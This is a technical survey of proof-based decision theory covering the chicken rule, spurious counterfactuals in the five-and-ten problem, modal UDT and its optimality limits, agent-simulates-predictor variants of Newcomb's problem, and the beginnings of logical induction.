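Both of these agents apply the chicken rule as a separate step. In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) studied agents without this step and found that they are safe only if their search order has the same effect.

For each action, these agents have a list of possible utilities in a fixed order. The agent goes down the list, using an oracle to check whether PA proves that the action yields each utility, and records the first one with a proof. After doing this for every action, it takes the action with the highest recorded utility. The world is fair, so the payoff depends only on the action, and PA can prove what each action really yields.

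For each action, such an agent records either the true utility or the first one on the list. If it records a false utility, PA has proved both a true and a false value for the same action, and so has proved that the agent does not take that action. Every conditional about that action is then provable, including the first one the agent checks.

In the five-and-ten problem, let the list for the $10 begin with 0 and the list for the $5 begin with 5. The agent then takes the $5:

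1. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take the $10.
2. The oracle then answers yes to the first question about the $10, and the agent records 0 for it.
3. For the $5 it records 5, which is both the true value and the first on the list.
4. The agent therefore takes the $5, and does not take the $10.
5. PA can verify all this, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent does not take the $10.

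Now suppose every list begins with ∞, a symbol that ranks above all the real utilities. PA can prove that an action yields ∞ only by refuting the action. If PA refuted any action, the agent would take an action that PA had refuted, and PA would be unsound. Since PA is sound, it refutes no action, so the agent records the true utilities and takes the best action. Asking about ∞ first is another form of the chicken rule. If there is a highest possible utility, the lists can begin with that instead.

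Benson-Tilsen proves that no other search order guarantees the best result for an agent that starts knowing only which actions and utilities are possible. Suppose the lowest starting value on any list is below some possible utility *y*, and a different action yields *y*. The Löbian argument then works as it did for the $10, and the agent never takes the action with the lowest starting value, even if that action is worth far more than *y*.

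This result applies only to a narrow class of agents, and Benson-Tilsen was not entirely happy with it. An agent that plays chicken seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its code. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. The obvious analogue is to take any action that has probability zero, but in a framework that Paul Christiano and others had developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences, this may only raise the action's probability from zero to an infinitesimal.

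### Trying the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm starts with the best outcome and looks for a policy that provably leads to it, so it doesn't need a separate chicken rule when it is choosing for itself. If the search stops at the best outcome, the algorithm has a proof that its policy leads there, and the proof's conclusion is true if PA is sound. If the search continues past the best outcome, PA has not ruled out the algorithm's choosing any of the policies. A proof that the algorithm won't choose a policy would vacuously imply that the policy leads to the best outcome, and the search would have stopped there.

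Soares and Fallenstein make the slightly stronger claim that PA cannot refute any policy. But if the first policy on the list provably leads to the best outcome, PA can prove that the algorithm returns this policy, and so it refutes all the others. This does no harm, since the agent already gets the best outcome.

The safeguard works only if the program that searches is also the program that acts. As the earlier example of the program "return Low" showed, any policy that PA refutes counts as reaching the best outcome. If Med is the first policy on the list, the algorithm recommends it even for a program that always returns High. When the algorithm evaluates itself, it adopts the policy it recommends, so recommending a refuted policy would contradict the refutation. A constant program returns the same thing whatever the algorithm recommends, so no contradiction arises. The algorithm can therefore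 choose its own policy, but it can't reliably identify what another program should have done.

### Modal UDT and its optimality theorem

Researchers turned to provability logic to prove general theorems about these agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* describes it as a modal logic for investigating what arithmetical theories can express about their own provability. Here, □P means that PA proves P. Slepnev proposed restating UDT in this logic, and *From halting oracles to modal logic* explains how to turn his algorithm into formulas. Nobody can run an agent that needs an oracle, but an ordinary program can efficiently check which sentences of provability logic are true and so work out what the agent would do.

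Let A₁, A₂ and so on say which action the agent takes, and let U₁, U₂ and so on say which outcome it gets, numbered from the best down. Modal UDT goes through the outcomes in order and, for each outcome, through the actions. It takes action *i* as soon as it comes to a pair for which

□(Aᵢ → Uⱼ)

is true. If there is no such pair, it takes action 1 by default. In the definition of a modal agent, statements about the world may appear only inside a box, since the agent can prove things about the world but cannot run it. This restriction ensures that any agent and any problem together have exactly one result, even though each refers to the other.

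Benja Fallenstein's optimality theorem covers problems that are provably fair, or "extensional", meaning that provability logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. For every such problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT gets the best outcome any agent can get if it searches for proofs from PA plus φ.

The proof takes φ to be a list of each action's actual outcome. From this list, the agent can prove that the best action leads to the best attainable outcome, so its search stops there at the latest. It can't stop earlier, at a better outcome, because it would first have to prove that some action leads to that outcome, and it would then take that action. Since its axioms are true, it would get an outcome better than the best attainable one, which is impossible.

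An axiom that lists the result of every action already contains the answer. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger theorem, which Christiano had suggested. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival modal decision theory if modal UDT's proof system can prove what the rival does and gets. According to a comment there, the special axioms are unnecessary. It is enough to add that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on for enough steps, because these axioms eventually settle every sentence of provability logic that has no free variables. According to another comment, the result should also hold for the version with an explicit chicken rule.

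### Fair problems that are evil

The theorem guarantees a strong enough proof system for each fair problem, but no single system is strong enough for all of them. The forum member drnickbone showed this with "evil" problems, each of which targets one decision theory, the victim. Any decision theory can be the victim. The problem computes what the victim would do in that same problem, then gives the second-best outcome to every agent that does the same and the best outcome to every agent that does something else. It is fair because two agents that act alike always get the same outcome. Yet the victim gets the second-best outcome, while a very simple agent that always takes a different action gets the best.

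Each version of modal UDT therefore fails on the evil problem designed for it, although a version with more axioms can succeed on that problem. Private randomness does not help in general either, because with three or more actions the problem can reward the action that the agent is least likely to take.

An agent perhaps shouldn't be expected to match rivals that can compute something it cannot. A commenter proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT should do at least as well as any rival if someone tells it what the rival does. The same commenter then found a counterexample in a variant of Newcomb's problem, where the opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a UDT agent would one-box after hearing that a CDT agent takes both boxes. The UDT agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000. The CDT agent's choice doesn't affect the prediction, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

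*Third-person counterfactuals* questions the optimality theorem's comparison between an agent and a different agent. The relevant comparison seems to be with the same agent acting differently. By this standard, the evil problems are much less of a worry, because if the victim had acted differently, the prediction would have changed too, and the victim would still have received the second-best outcome. But it is harder to prove anything about this standard, since it requires a theory of logical counterfactuals.

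### When the world predicts the agent by proof

The theorem covers worlds that run the agent and whose payoff depends only on its action. Newcomb's problem is such a world if the predictor runs the agent. If the predictor instead searches for a proof of what the agent will do, the payoff may depend on more than the action, and the theorem does not apply.

Patrick LaVictoire published a pair of worlds, worked out with Marcello Herreshoff, in which no modal agent can do well in both. One world gives the good outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action *a*, and the other gives it if PA proves that the agent does not take *a*. Always taking *a* succeeds in the first world, and never taking it succeeds in the second. But a modal agent's choice depends only on what PA proves. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, and the agent would act the same way in both worlds. PA can prove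 this. So if PA proved that the agent takes *a* in one world and not in the other, it would also prove its own consistency, which it cannot do.

The difficulty disappears if the worlds use a much stronger proof system than PA. An agent can then succeed in both worlds by taking one action if its own proof search succeeds and another if it fails, according to a comment under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*.

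A variant of the five-and-ten problem reveals a more serious fault, because here the chicken rule itself creates a spurious counterfactual. Action 2 always gives a middling outcome. Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it gives the worst. Any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome, since PA does not prove falsehoods. But modal UDT takes action 2:

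1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets the worst outcome".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves that action 2 gives the middling outcome, so the agent's search stops there at the latest. It can have chosen action 1 only because PA proves that action 1 gives the best or the middling outcome.
3. PA has then proved two incompatible outcomes for action 1, so it proves that the agent does not take action 1.
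4. By the terms of the problem, the agent gets the worst outcome.
5. So if the sentence in step 1 is provable, it is true. PA can verify this, and by Löb's theorem it proves the sentence.

The agent now has a proof of what each action leads to, and it has no way to tell that one of these proofs is misleading. The chicken rule keeps it consistent with PA that the agent takes action 1. But the agent would take action 1 only if PA had proved that it wouldn't. The proof about action 1 therefore describes only a world in which PA proves something false, and the problem penalizes the agent in exactly that world. A proof system stronger than PA avoids this error, but one can rewrite the problem so that the stronger system fails too.

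### Two agents that differ only in search order

The halting-oracle agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its chicken rule goes through the actions one at a time, and one might expect that the order makes no difference. But suppose that A checks defection first and its opponent A′, otherwise the same program, checks cooperation first. With the same payoffs as before, A then gives up without choosing anything:

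1. PA cannot prove that it is consistent. Everything it proves must therefore also hold in the imaginary case in which it is inconsistent.
2. In that case PA proves everything, so each agent takes the first action that its chicken rule checks. A defects and gets 3, while A′ cooperates and gets 0.
3. So the only utility that PA could prove for A's defecting is 3, and the only one it could prove for the cooperation of A′ is 0.
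4. A′ does not cooperate. Either it finds no utility for cooperating and gives up, or it finds 0, which is worse than anything it can get by defecting.
5. A does not cooperate either. To choose at all, it needs a proven utility for defecting, which can only be 3, and cooperating yields at most 2.
6. Could A defect? It would need a proof that defecting yields 3. PA is sound, so A′ would then cooperate, which step 4 rules out. A therefore gives up.

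This very small difference between two agents prevents cooperation even though the game is symmetric. Slepnev replied that his proof covered only identical agents. He asked whether an agent should cooperate with a slightly modified version of itself when it cannot prove that the other won't exploit it. He thought of UDT as essentially a theory for one player, who looks for exact logical copies of itself in the world, and suspected that games between different players need a new idea.

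Proof-based agents can cooperate without being identical. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) uses provability logic to construct programs that do this and never cooperate with an opponent that defects. But these programs are built for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When discussing his oracle agent, Slepnev remarked that solutions of this kind work because the designer has chosen in advance which outcome to aim for. If the players' payoffs differ, it isn't obvious which outcome that should be, and he didn't know how to start solving that problem.

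### Later repairs

One attempt to avoid the problem with search order drops the chicken rule. The agent looks at all theorems of the form "if A() = *a*, then U() is at least *u*" and returns the action with the highest *u*, or an error message if there is no highest *u*. This agent always returns the error. Suppose PA proves that it does. Then PA also proves that the agent takes none of the actions, so it proves arbitrarily high utilities for all of them. There is therefore no highest *u*, and the agent returns the error. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent returns the error, and the agent does so.

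*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that spurious counterfactuals can get past the rule through things correlated with the action. Suppose an agent always pictures a number just before choosing it, and never at any other time. From scans of its brain, one might prove that it will picture 5 without first proving anything about its choice. One can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will have pictured 10. Taking the $10 then implies a contradiction, and so implies any utility. The post gives a similar example with a perfect predictor in place of the mental picture.

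The argument doesn't work against an agent with an oracle. The two facts about the picture together prove that the agent does not take the $10, and whenever such a proof exists, the chicken rule makes the agent take the $10. An agent with a limited search is more vulnerable, because it may find the bad conditional without finding the refutation. The post also calls the rule a hack because it rules out one contradiction without specifying how to construct counterfactuals. The variant of the five-and-ten problem in which the rule itself misleads the agent supports this criticism.

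A more radical repair has the agent prove theorems about modified versions of itself. The world program takes an agent as an argument. To evaluate an action, the agent constructs a version of itself that always takes that action in the present situation and otherwise behaves as before, then proves what the world program returns for that version. In the five-and-ten problem, the proofs are about one program that returns 5 and another that returns 10. Neither program searches for proofs, so Löb's theorem can't be used to derive a spurious proof, and the agent takes the $10 regardless of its search order.

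A commenter replied that this is basically CDT, because it sets the action by hand and leaves everything else unchanged. The proposer answered that it was meant only to get very simple decisions right, and that the same method could be used in other decision theories. But the proposal also describes a case where the method hurts the agent. When the opponent cooperates only if the agent's cooperation depends on the opponent's, the agent evaluates cooperating by considering a version of itself that always cooperates. The opponent would defect against that version, so the agent sees no benefit in cooperating and defects.

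Whether the agent behaves like CDT in Newcomb's problem depends on how the world program is written. If the program runs its argument twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice, the replacement changes both and the agent one-boxes. If the predictor is a separate program like Nesov's A2, the replacement doesn't affect the prediction and the agent takes both boxes. Benson-Tilsen had already considered the shortcut of putting each policy in the agent's place and proving what it would earn. This gives the right values in a fair world, but Benson-Tilsen set it aside because proof search was meant to let agents recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

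## Agents that can simulate their predictor

The chicken rule protects an agent from proofs about its own action, but an agent with enough computing power can also go wrong through proofs about its predictor. In April 2010, the computer scientist Gary Drescher described such a case, a version of Newcomb's problem that forum members call "agent simulates predictor" (ASP).

In ASP, the predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, so it works out the agent's choice from the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent can simulate the predictor in every detail. A UDT agent does this and learns the prediction before it chooses. The prediction then has probability 1 whichever action the agent considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent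 gets $1,000.

An agent that takes only the opaque box, without simulating anything, gets $1,000,000. The stronger agent gets $999,000 less because it can compute more.

### Slepnev's formal version

In May 2011, Slepnev restated ASP with the same kind of agent and world programs as in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. Written out as code, with P for the predictor, the problem is:

```
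def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if P() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1: return opaque
    else:        return opaque + 1000

def P():
    search all proofs up to length N for one of "A() = 1" or "A() = 2"
    return the action it names; if there is no such proof, return 2
```

The agent A searches all proofs up to a much larger length M and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. Slepnev did not at first specify what P does if it finds no proof, but he later suggested that it should leave the opaque box empty, as it does here. P also has an advantage of its own, since its axioms include the statement that A's proof system is consistent. It can therefore reason as follows:

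1. A can search far enough to run P, so it will prove that the opaque box holds some amount X, which is either $0 or $1,000,000.
2. A will therefore prove that taking the opaque box yields X and that taking both yields X + 1,000.
3. A would take only the opaque box if it also found a proof that doing so yields more than X + 1,000.
4. Together with step 2, that proof would show that A does not take only the opaque box. But if A does take it, A's proof system can verify this by following A's run. The system would then be inconsistent.
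5. By P's extra axiom, A's system is consistent. So A takes both boxes.

This argument doesn't require determining X or following A's long search, so its proof is short enough for P to find. P leaves the opaque box empty, and A gets $1,000. If the one-line program "return 1" replaces A, P easily proves that the program takes only the opaque box, and it gets $1,000,000.

Adding the chicken rule to A would not help. A learns what is in the box by running P, but this doesn't let A prove that it won't take a particular action. A can prove that P has found a proof of "A() = 2", but it cannot conclude that A() = 2, because its axioms do not guarantee that P proves only true statements.

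### Stronger axioms or a longer search

Slepnev's agent has the longer search and his predictor has the stronger axioms. Patrick LaVictoire later compared this arrangement with its reverse, using PA as the weaker system and ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as the stronger one. ZFC can prove that PA is sound. In both cases the agent goes through the four possible payoffs from $1,001,000 down to $0, looking for a proof that some action yields that payoff, and takes the first action for which it finds one.

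In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs up to some large length, and the predictor searches PA proofs without a limit. ZFC proves that the predictor is right about the agent. PA is sound, so the agent takes any action that PA proves it takes. And because the agent's search is finite, a PA proof can trace it step by step to show what the agent does. ZFC therefore proves that taking only the opaque box yields $1,000,000. If ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes only that box and gets the million.

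In the second case, the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a limit, and the agent searches PA proofs without a limit. Because the predictor's search is finite, PA can prove its result. The agent therefore learns what is in the box and takes both boxes whether it is full or empty. ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes both boxes, so the predictor leaves the box empty.

In this second case, PA proves "if A() = 1, then U() = 0" and "if A() = 2, then U() = 1,000", but not "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000". A commenter found this more worrying than if PA had proved both conditionals about one-boxing, or neither. If it had proved both, they would contradict each other and the agent could detect that something was wrong.

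The same commenter mentioned a possible defence of the agent. PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent, so as far as PA can show, one-boxing might mean that the predictor had made a mistake and left the box empty. Perhaps an agent that has no reason to trust the predictor should take both boxes.

Adding the soundness of ZFC to the agent's axioms, so that it trusts the predictor, would not be enough. If the predictor proved that the agent two-boxes, the agent could conclude that it does not one-box. It could then prove, vacuously, that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, and would one-box, making the prediction false. So a sound predictor finds no proof of two-boxing. It finds no proof of one-boxing either, because the agent would then know that the box was full and take both. The predictor leaves the box empty by default, and the agent, which can compute this, takes both boxes and gets the same $1,000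 as before.

*Agent simulates predictor using second level oracles*, which develops an idea of Jessica Taylor's, removes the limits on proof length for both the agent and the predictor. An ordinary halting oracle can determine whether a proof exists in a system such as ZFC. A second-level oracle can do this for a system that contains a halting oracle's answers. The post constructs such a system by adding to PA every true statement of the form "every number has property F", where a finite calculation can check F for any given number. One of these statements is that PA is consistent, which means that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA.

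This enlarged system can determine what an agent with an ordinary oracle does. If a proof that the agent looks for exists, the system can exhibit it. If there is none, the statement that no number encodes such a proof is one of the new axioms. ZFC in turn proves that the enlarged system is sound, so the results are the same as before:

| Agent | Predictor | Agent's choice and payoff |
|---|---|---|
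| ZFC, limited search | PA, unlimited search | opaque box only, $1,000,000 |
| PA, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | both boxes, $1,000 |
| ZFC, ordinary oracle | enlarged PA, second-level oracle | opaque box only, $1,000,000 |
| enlarged PA, second-level oracle | ZFC, ordinary oracle | both boxes, $1,000 |

A better oracle therefore doesn't solve the problem, since the agent that has it is the one that loses. Reflective oracles instead let programs of equal power reason about each other.

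### A bargaining game

In ASP the predictor gains nothing from the agent's loss, but in other games a weaker player can profit from the stronger player's ability to predict. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner’s Dilemma* considers a game that Slepnev described in 2011 and Soares and Fallenstein later discussed. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human, but not vice versa.

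The human reasons that the agent will predict his number and give the best reply to it, so he writes 9. The agent simulates him, finds that he writes 9, and writes 1, because that earns it $1 and any other number earns it nothing. The human only needs to know that the agent predicts well and prefers more money. Writing 10 would be risky for him, because every reply would then earn the agent nothing, and it would have no reason to choose 0.

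The agent could adopt a policy that punishes greed. It could answer any number up to 5 with the number that brings the total to 10, and answer anything higher with 10, so that both get nothing. A human who foresaw this would write 5, and each player would get $5. But if the human does not foresee it and writes 9, the agent gets nothing instead of $1. The human can be stubborn too, and if both insist on 9, both get nothing. This makes the game harder than ASP, where the agent should at least clearly aim for the million.

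Drescher said he distilled ASP from versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had already discussed. In that game, a difference in power can leave both players worse off than if they had both cooperated. If the stronger player can work out the weaker one's move, it treats that move as fixed and defects, as a CDT agent would. The weaker player can foresee this without a simulation, so it defects too.

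### Is the problem fair?

Some readers of Slepnev's post thought the problem itself was flawed. One of them distinguished a strategy, which maps observations to decisions, from a decision theory, which takes a description of the world and produces a strategy. In this scheme, the world is allowed to respond only to the strategy. The predictor in ASP also considers how the agent arrives at its strategy, so the reader called the problem ill-posed.

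ASP is not a fair problem in the sense of the last section, because agents that act alike can get different payoffs. For example, a program might always take only the opaque box, but first run a calculation so complicated that no proof up to length N shows what the program will do. P leaves the box empty, so this program gets nothing, while "return 1" gets $1,000,000 for the same action. The optimality theorem for modal UDT therefore doesn't apply.

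The predictor in ASP fills the box for any agent that it can prove will one-box, whereas the evil problems each penalize one particular agent. Anyone who has to predict a more powerful agent must rely on a shortcut like this proof, so a theory that excludes ASP also excludes most realistic predictors of powerful agents.

Another reader objected to the predictor's extra axiom. The agent cannot have a matching axiom about the predictor, because if each system proved the other consistent, each could also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent. The reader argued that without this one-sided advantage, the predictor would find no proof of what the agent does. Even if that is right, removing the axiom would not help the agent, because the predictor leaves the box empty by default when it finds no proof.

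A third reader thought that the problem contradicts itself by assuming both that the predictor foresees the agent's choice and that the prediction stays the same whatever the agent chooses. The programs are consistent, since P makes a single prediction and it is correct. The second assumption is part of how A compares its options, so the objection applies to A's reasoning and not to the problem.

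One commenter drew ASP as a game tree in which the agent first learns the prediction and then chooses. There are four policies:

- take only the opaque box whatever the prediction: $1,000,000
- take both boxes whatever the prediction: $1,000
- do what the predictor predicts: at most $1,000,000
- do the opposite: $1,001,000 if the predictor predicts one-boxing, and $0 if it predicts two-boxing

It is unclear what the predictor would predict for an agent that always does the opposite of what is predicted. If it predicts one-boxing with probability *y*, this policy is worth *y* × $1,001,000, which is more than $1,000,000 only if *y* is above 1000/1001. Otherwise the best policy is to take only the opaque box, even after computing that it is empty. The commenter compared this to Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An updateless agent leaves the extra $1,000 because its policy also affects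 what happens in the other case, and it pays in counterfactual mugging for the same kind of reason.

Slepnev replied that a theory still has to explain why this is the right diagram. The agent derives the prediction from facts it already has, rather than observing it. In the diagram, the agent was once uncertain about the prediction, but a proof-based agent has no such earlier state. This reply seems right to me. UDT's idea of choosing policies gives a good answer in ASP, but proof-based UDT cannot apply it to facts that the agent can prove.

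### One-sided searches and bounded Löb

Slepnev thought that an agent could cooperate with the predictor if it looked only for proofs in favour of one outcome. The explanation uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let S(*k*) be a sentence about the number *k*. Suppose PA proves that, for every large enough *k*, if S(*k*) has a proof of at most *k* characters, then S(*k*) is true. Then PA proves S(*k*) for every large enough *k*. The proof for each *k* mostly consists of applying one general theorem to *k*, so its length grows only about as fast as the number of digits in *k*, and it fits within *k* characters.

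*AI cooperation in practice*, which Slepnev wrote under his forum name Cousin it, applies this idea to a program that has access to its own source code. The program searches all proofs up to a fixed length for a proof that it returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it does the same for 2, then for 3, and returns 0 if all three searches fail. A proof within the limit that the program returns 1 would therefore make it return 1. By bounded Löb, such a proof exists if the limit is large enough, so the program returns 1.

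An agent in ASP can search for a proof that the predictor fills the opaque box, take only that box if it finds one, and otherwise take both. Suppose the predictor uses the same proof system and fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. A short proof that the predictor fills the box and the agent one-boxes would lead both programs to do so, so by bounded Löb such a proof exists. This requires both programs to have large enough limits on proof length, and the predictor's limit must allow proofs long enough to write down the agent's limit. The agent then gets the million, even though it has proved that the box is full and could take the extra $1,000.

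This agent succeeds because its designer chose the outcome in advance, as with the programs built to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Given a new problem, it cannot work out which outcome to look for.

The reverse design, which one-boxes unless it finds bad news, can do even worse than two-boxing. The reason appears in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), which studies programs that read each other's code. One, DupocBot, cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent cooperates, and defects otherwise. CupodBot does the reverse, cooperating unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

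What these two programs do against each other was an open problem, which Duclaux and colleagues solve with a "transposition argument". The basic idea is to swap "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere, which turns each program into the other. If the proof system treats the two words alike, the swap also turns every proof into another proof of the same length:

1. Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. The swap turns it into a proof, of the same length, that DupocBot defects.
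2. CupodBot finds this second proof and defects. DupocBot, having found the first, cooperates.
3. Both proofs then have false conclusions, which is impossible if the system is sound.
4. The same happens if CupodBot is the one that finds a proof. So both searches fail, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

A search can therefore fail even though its failure cannot be proved within the same budget. A few more lines would turn a proof that DupocBot's search fails into a proof that DupocBot defects, and CupodBot would have found it. The short argument above assumes that the proof system is sound, which the system cannot prove about itself. One could also check every possible proof up to length *k*, but their number grows exponentially with *k*. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, but some of the results still depend on an open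 question about proof length.

Duclaux and colleagues do not draw the link to ASP, which is an inference from this result. If filling the box and one-boxing count as cooperating, a predictor that fills the box only if it proves that the agent will one-box behaves like DupocBot. An agent that one-boxes unless it can prove that the box is empty behaves like CupodBot. If both searches have the same limit, both fail, and the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent treats the lack of a proof that the box is empty as a reason to expect it to be full, so it takes only that box and gets nothing.

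### Doing the opposite of a prediction

In March 2012, Nesov described what he called the diagonal method for making an agent unpredictable. The agent simulates a predictor and, if the predictor reaches a conclusion about what the agent will do, does the opposite. The same method proves that no program can determine for every program whether it halts.

An agent in ASP wants the predictor to foresee one-boxing, so it should reverse only a prediction of two-boxing. This alone is not enough. The predictor can no longer prove that the agent two-boxes, but if it proves nothing else, the box stays empty. The agent must also one-box if the predictor has proved that it will. Suppose it follows both rules, and takes both boxes only if the predictor has proved nothing:

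1. Suppose there is a proof, within the predictor's limit, that the agent one-boxes.
2. The predictor's search then ends with a proof about the agent, either this one or a proof that the agent two-boxes.
3. In both cases the agent one-boxes.
4. So if such a proof exists, the agent one-boxes. The predictor's system can verify this from the two programs, and by bounded Löb it proves that the agent one-boxes if the limit is large enough.

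The predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. Step 3 needs the diagonal rule. Without it, the predictor's system would have to prove that the search doesn't end with a proof of two-boxing, but the system cannot prove its own consistency.

This agent can simulate its predictor and still gets the million, but again someone has to write its rules. These rules require the agent to recognise which part of the world is the predictor and to know which prediction would be to its own advantage. In a problem that rewards a prediction of two-boxing, the same rules would make the agent choose wrongly.

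### Stopping early

A simpler suggestion is that the agent should stop thinking before it learns the prediction. A reader of Slepnev's post asked what would happen if the agent proved that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. The reply was that the agent could prove this, but existing versions of UDT had no way to act on it. The agent's mistake is to use the long proof, which it could in principle find and then ignore. Another suggestion was to let a proof mention its own length, so that the agent could account for how the payoff depends on that length. Slepnev wanted a decision theory that would do such things automatically, but said his formal version did not.

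He made some progress on the limited predictor problem, a simpler relative of ASP, and gave Wei Dai much of the credit. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes two-boxing if the agent has not finished by then. An agent with a halting oracle succeeds if N is large enough. The oracle does each difficult computation in a single step, so the agent can prove that it will finish in time, and it takes only the opaque box.

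Without an oracle, the agent has to reason about its own running time. Slepnev adapted the oracle-free agent from *A model of UDT without proof limits*, described in the last section. That agent limits its search for refutations to f(L), where L is the length of its longest utility proof. The new agent looks for proofs of "if A() = *a* and A takes fewer than g(L) steps, then U() = *u*", where g(L) is an upper bound on how long it will run. If f(L) is 10^L, then g(L) grows doubly exponentially. The agent succeeds if N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the natural proof that the predictor predicts the agent correctly. This is possible if N is enormous but has a short definition, such as a tower of three exponentials.

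This approach fails if N is a large random number. The predictor's code has to contain N, and a random number has no description much shorter than its digits. If N has 1,000 binary digits, any proof about the predictor is more than 1,000 bits long, because it has to quote the predictor's code. Searching all shorter candidate proofs takes about 2^1000 steps, which is more than N. By the time the agent finds a proof that it can trust the predictor, the predictor has stopped simulating it and assumed that it two-boxes.

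The agent therefore has to search long enough to find a proof that the predictor is reliable, but stop early enough for the predictor to follow its reasoning. There may be no proof length that satisfies both conditions. Slepnev's argument assumes that the agent goes through all proofs in order, and an agent that could find the right proof more directly might still finish in time.

The predictor in ASP also searches for proofs instead of running the agent, so it may understand a long search without following every step. But the agent may need axioms it doesn't have before it can trust such a predictor, and a longer search cannot supply them. One commenter described another obstacle for existing versions of UDT. Even if the agent would do best to use only a small part of its computing power, it does not know in advance that it will, so it finds no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to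 predict one-boxing.

Two variants of ASP prevent the agent from stopping early. In the first, the agent must output a correct simulation of the predictor together with its choice, and gets nothing if the simulation is wrong. In the second, the agent receives encrypted rules and the result of the simulation is the key, so it doesn't know that it is facing a version of Newcomb's problem until it has run the simulation. In both variants, the agent has to learn the prediction and then choose as if it had not, perhaps by going back to the beliefs it held earlier.

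Another proposal was to have the agent assign a probability to the predictor's reliability instead of proving it. An agent that cannot prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent might still consider this very likely, and so take only the opaque box. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, because when the agent evaluates two-boxing, it might treat that action as evidence that the axioms are inconsistent. It would then have no reason to expect the opaque box to be empty if it two-boxes, and might take both boxes despite its initial confidence in the predictor.

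## Logical uncertainty and the value of actions not taken

An agent needs a way to be uncertain about mathematics if it has to assign a probability to the consistency of its predictor's axioms, or act before it can finish all the relevant calculations. Wei Dai's original theory relied on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for this, but didn't specify how it would work. In 2016, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a precise candidate, the logical inductor. It has many desirable properties, but an agent that uses it to compare actions can still take the $5 instead of the $10.

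### Why ordinary probability theory is not enough

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computer that runs a known program. We might be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss we did not see, in which case we need an observation to find out. Or we might be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and we haven't done the calculation, in which case we can find out by reasoning alone.

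Standard probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. It requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", because a true statement is implied by every statement. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. By the same law, every theorem has probability 1. What an agent's source code returns is also a theorem, so an agent that knows its own code would have to be certain of its action before choosing it.

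The usual defence of these laws is the Dutch book argument that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a mathematical fact can get anyone who is unsure of it to accept such bets, so to be safe, one would have to know all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore weaken the requirement by considering only bookmakers with limited computing power.

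### Prices for mathematical sentences

A logical inductor gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1 on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 75%. A slow theorem prover publishes more theorems every day. For example, on day *n* it might publish all the theorems that PA can prove in at most *n* characters. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. Each trader is a program that produces its orders for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

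Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, and a trader bought one share a day. Once the theorem prover proved the sentence, each new share would still cost 50 cents but be worth $1. The trader's profit would grow without limit, although it never risked more than it spent before the proof.

In the general definition, the trader's cash and shares have a value each day under every assignment of true or false to sentences that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the theorems published by then. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days and assignments, have a lower limit but no upper limit. The prices form a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, adds that polynomial time is not crucial to the definition.

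A trader can make money without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose PA proves "X or Y" but proves neither X nor Y. Ten shares of X at 20 cents and ten of Y at 30 cents cost $5 in total. At least one of X and Y is true, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the prices stayed there, the trader could repeat this trade forever. The criterion therefore forces prices to respect logical relations between sentences, even sentences that nobody can prove or refute.

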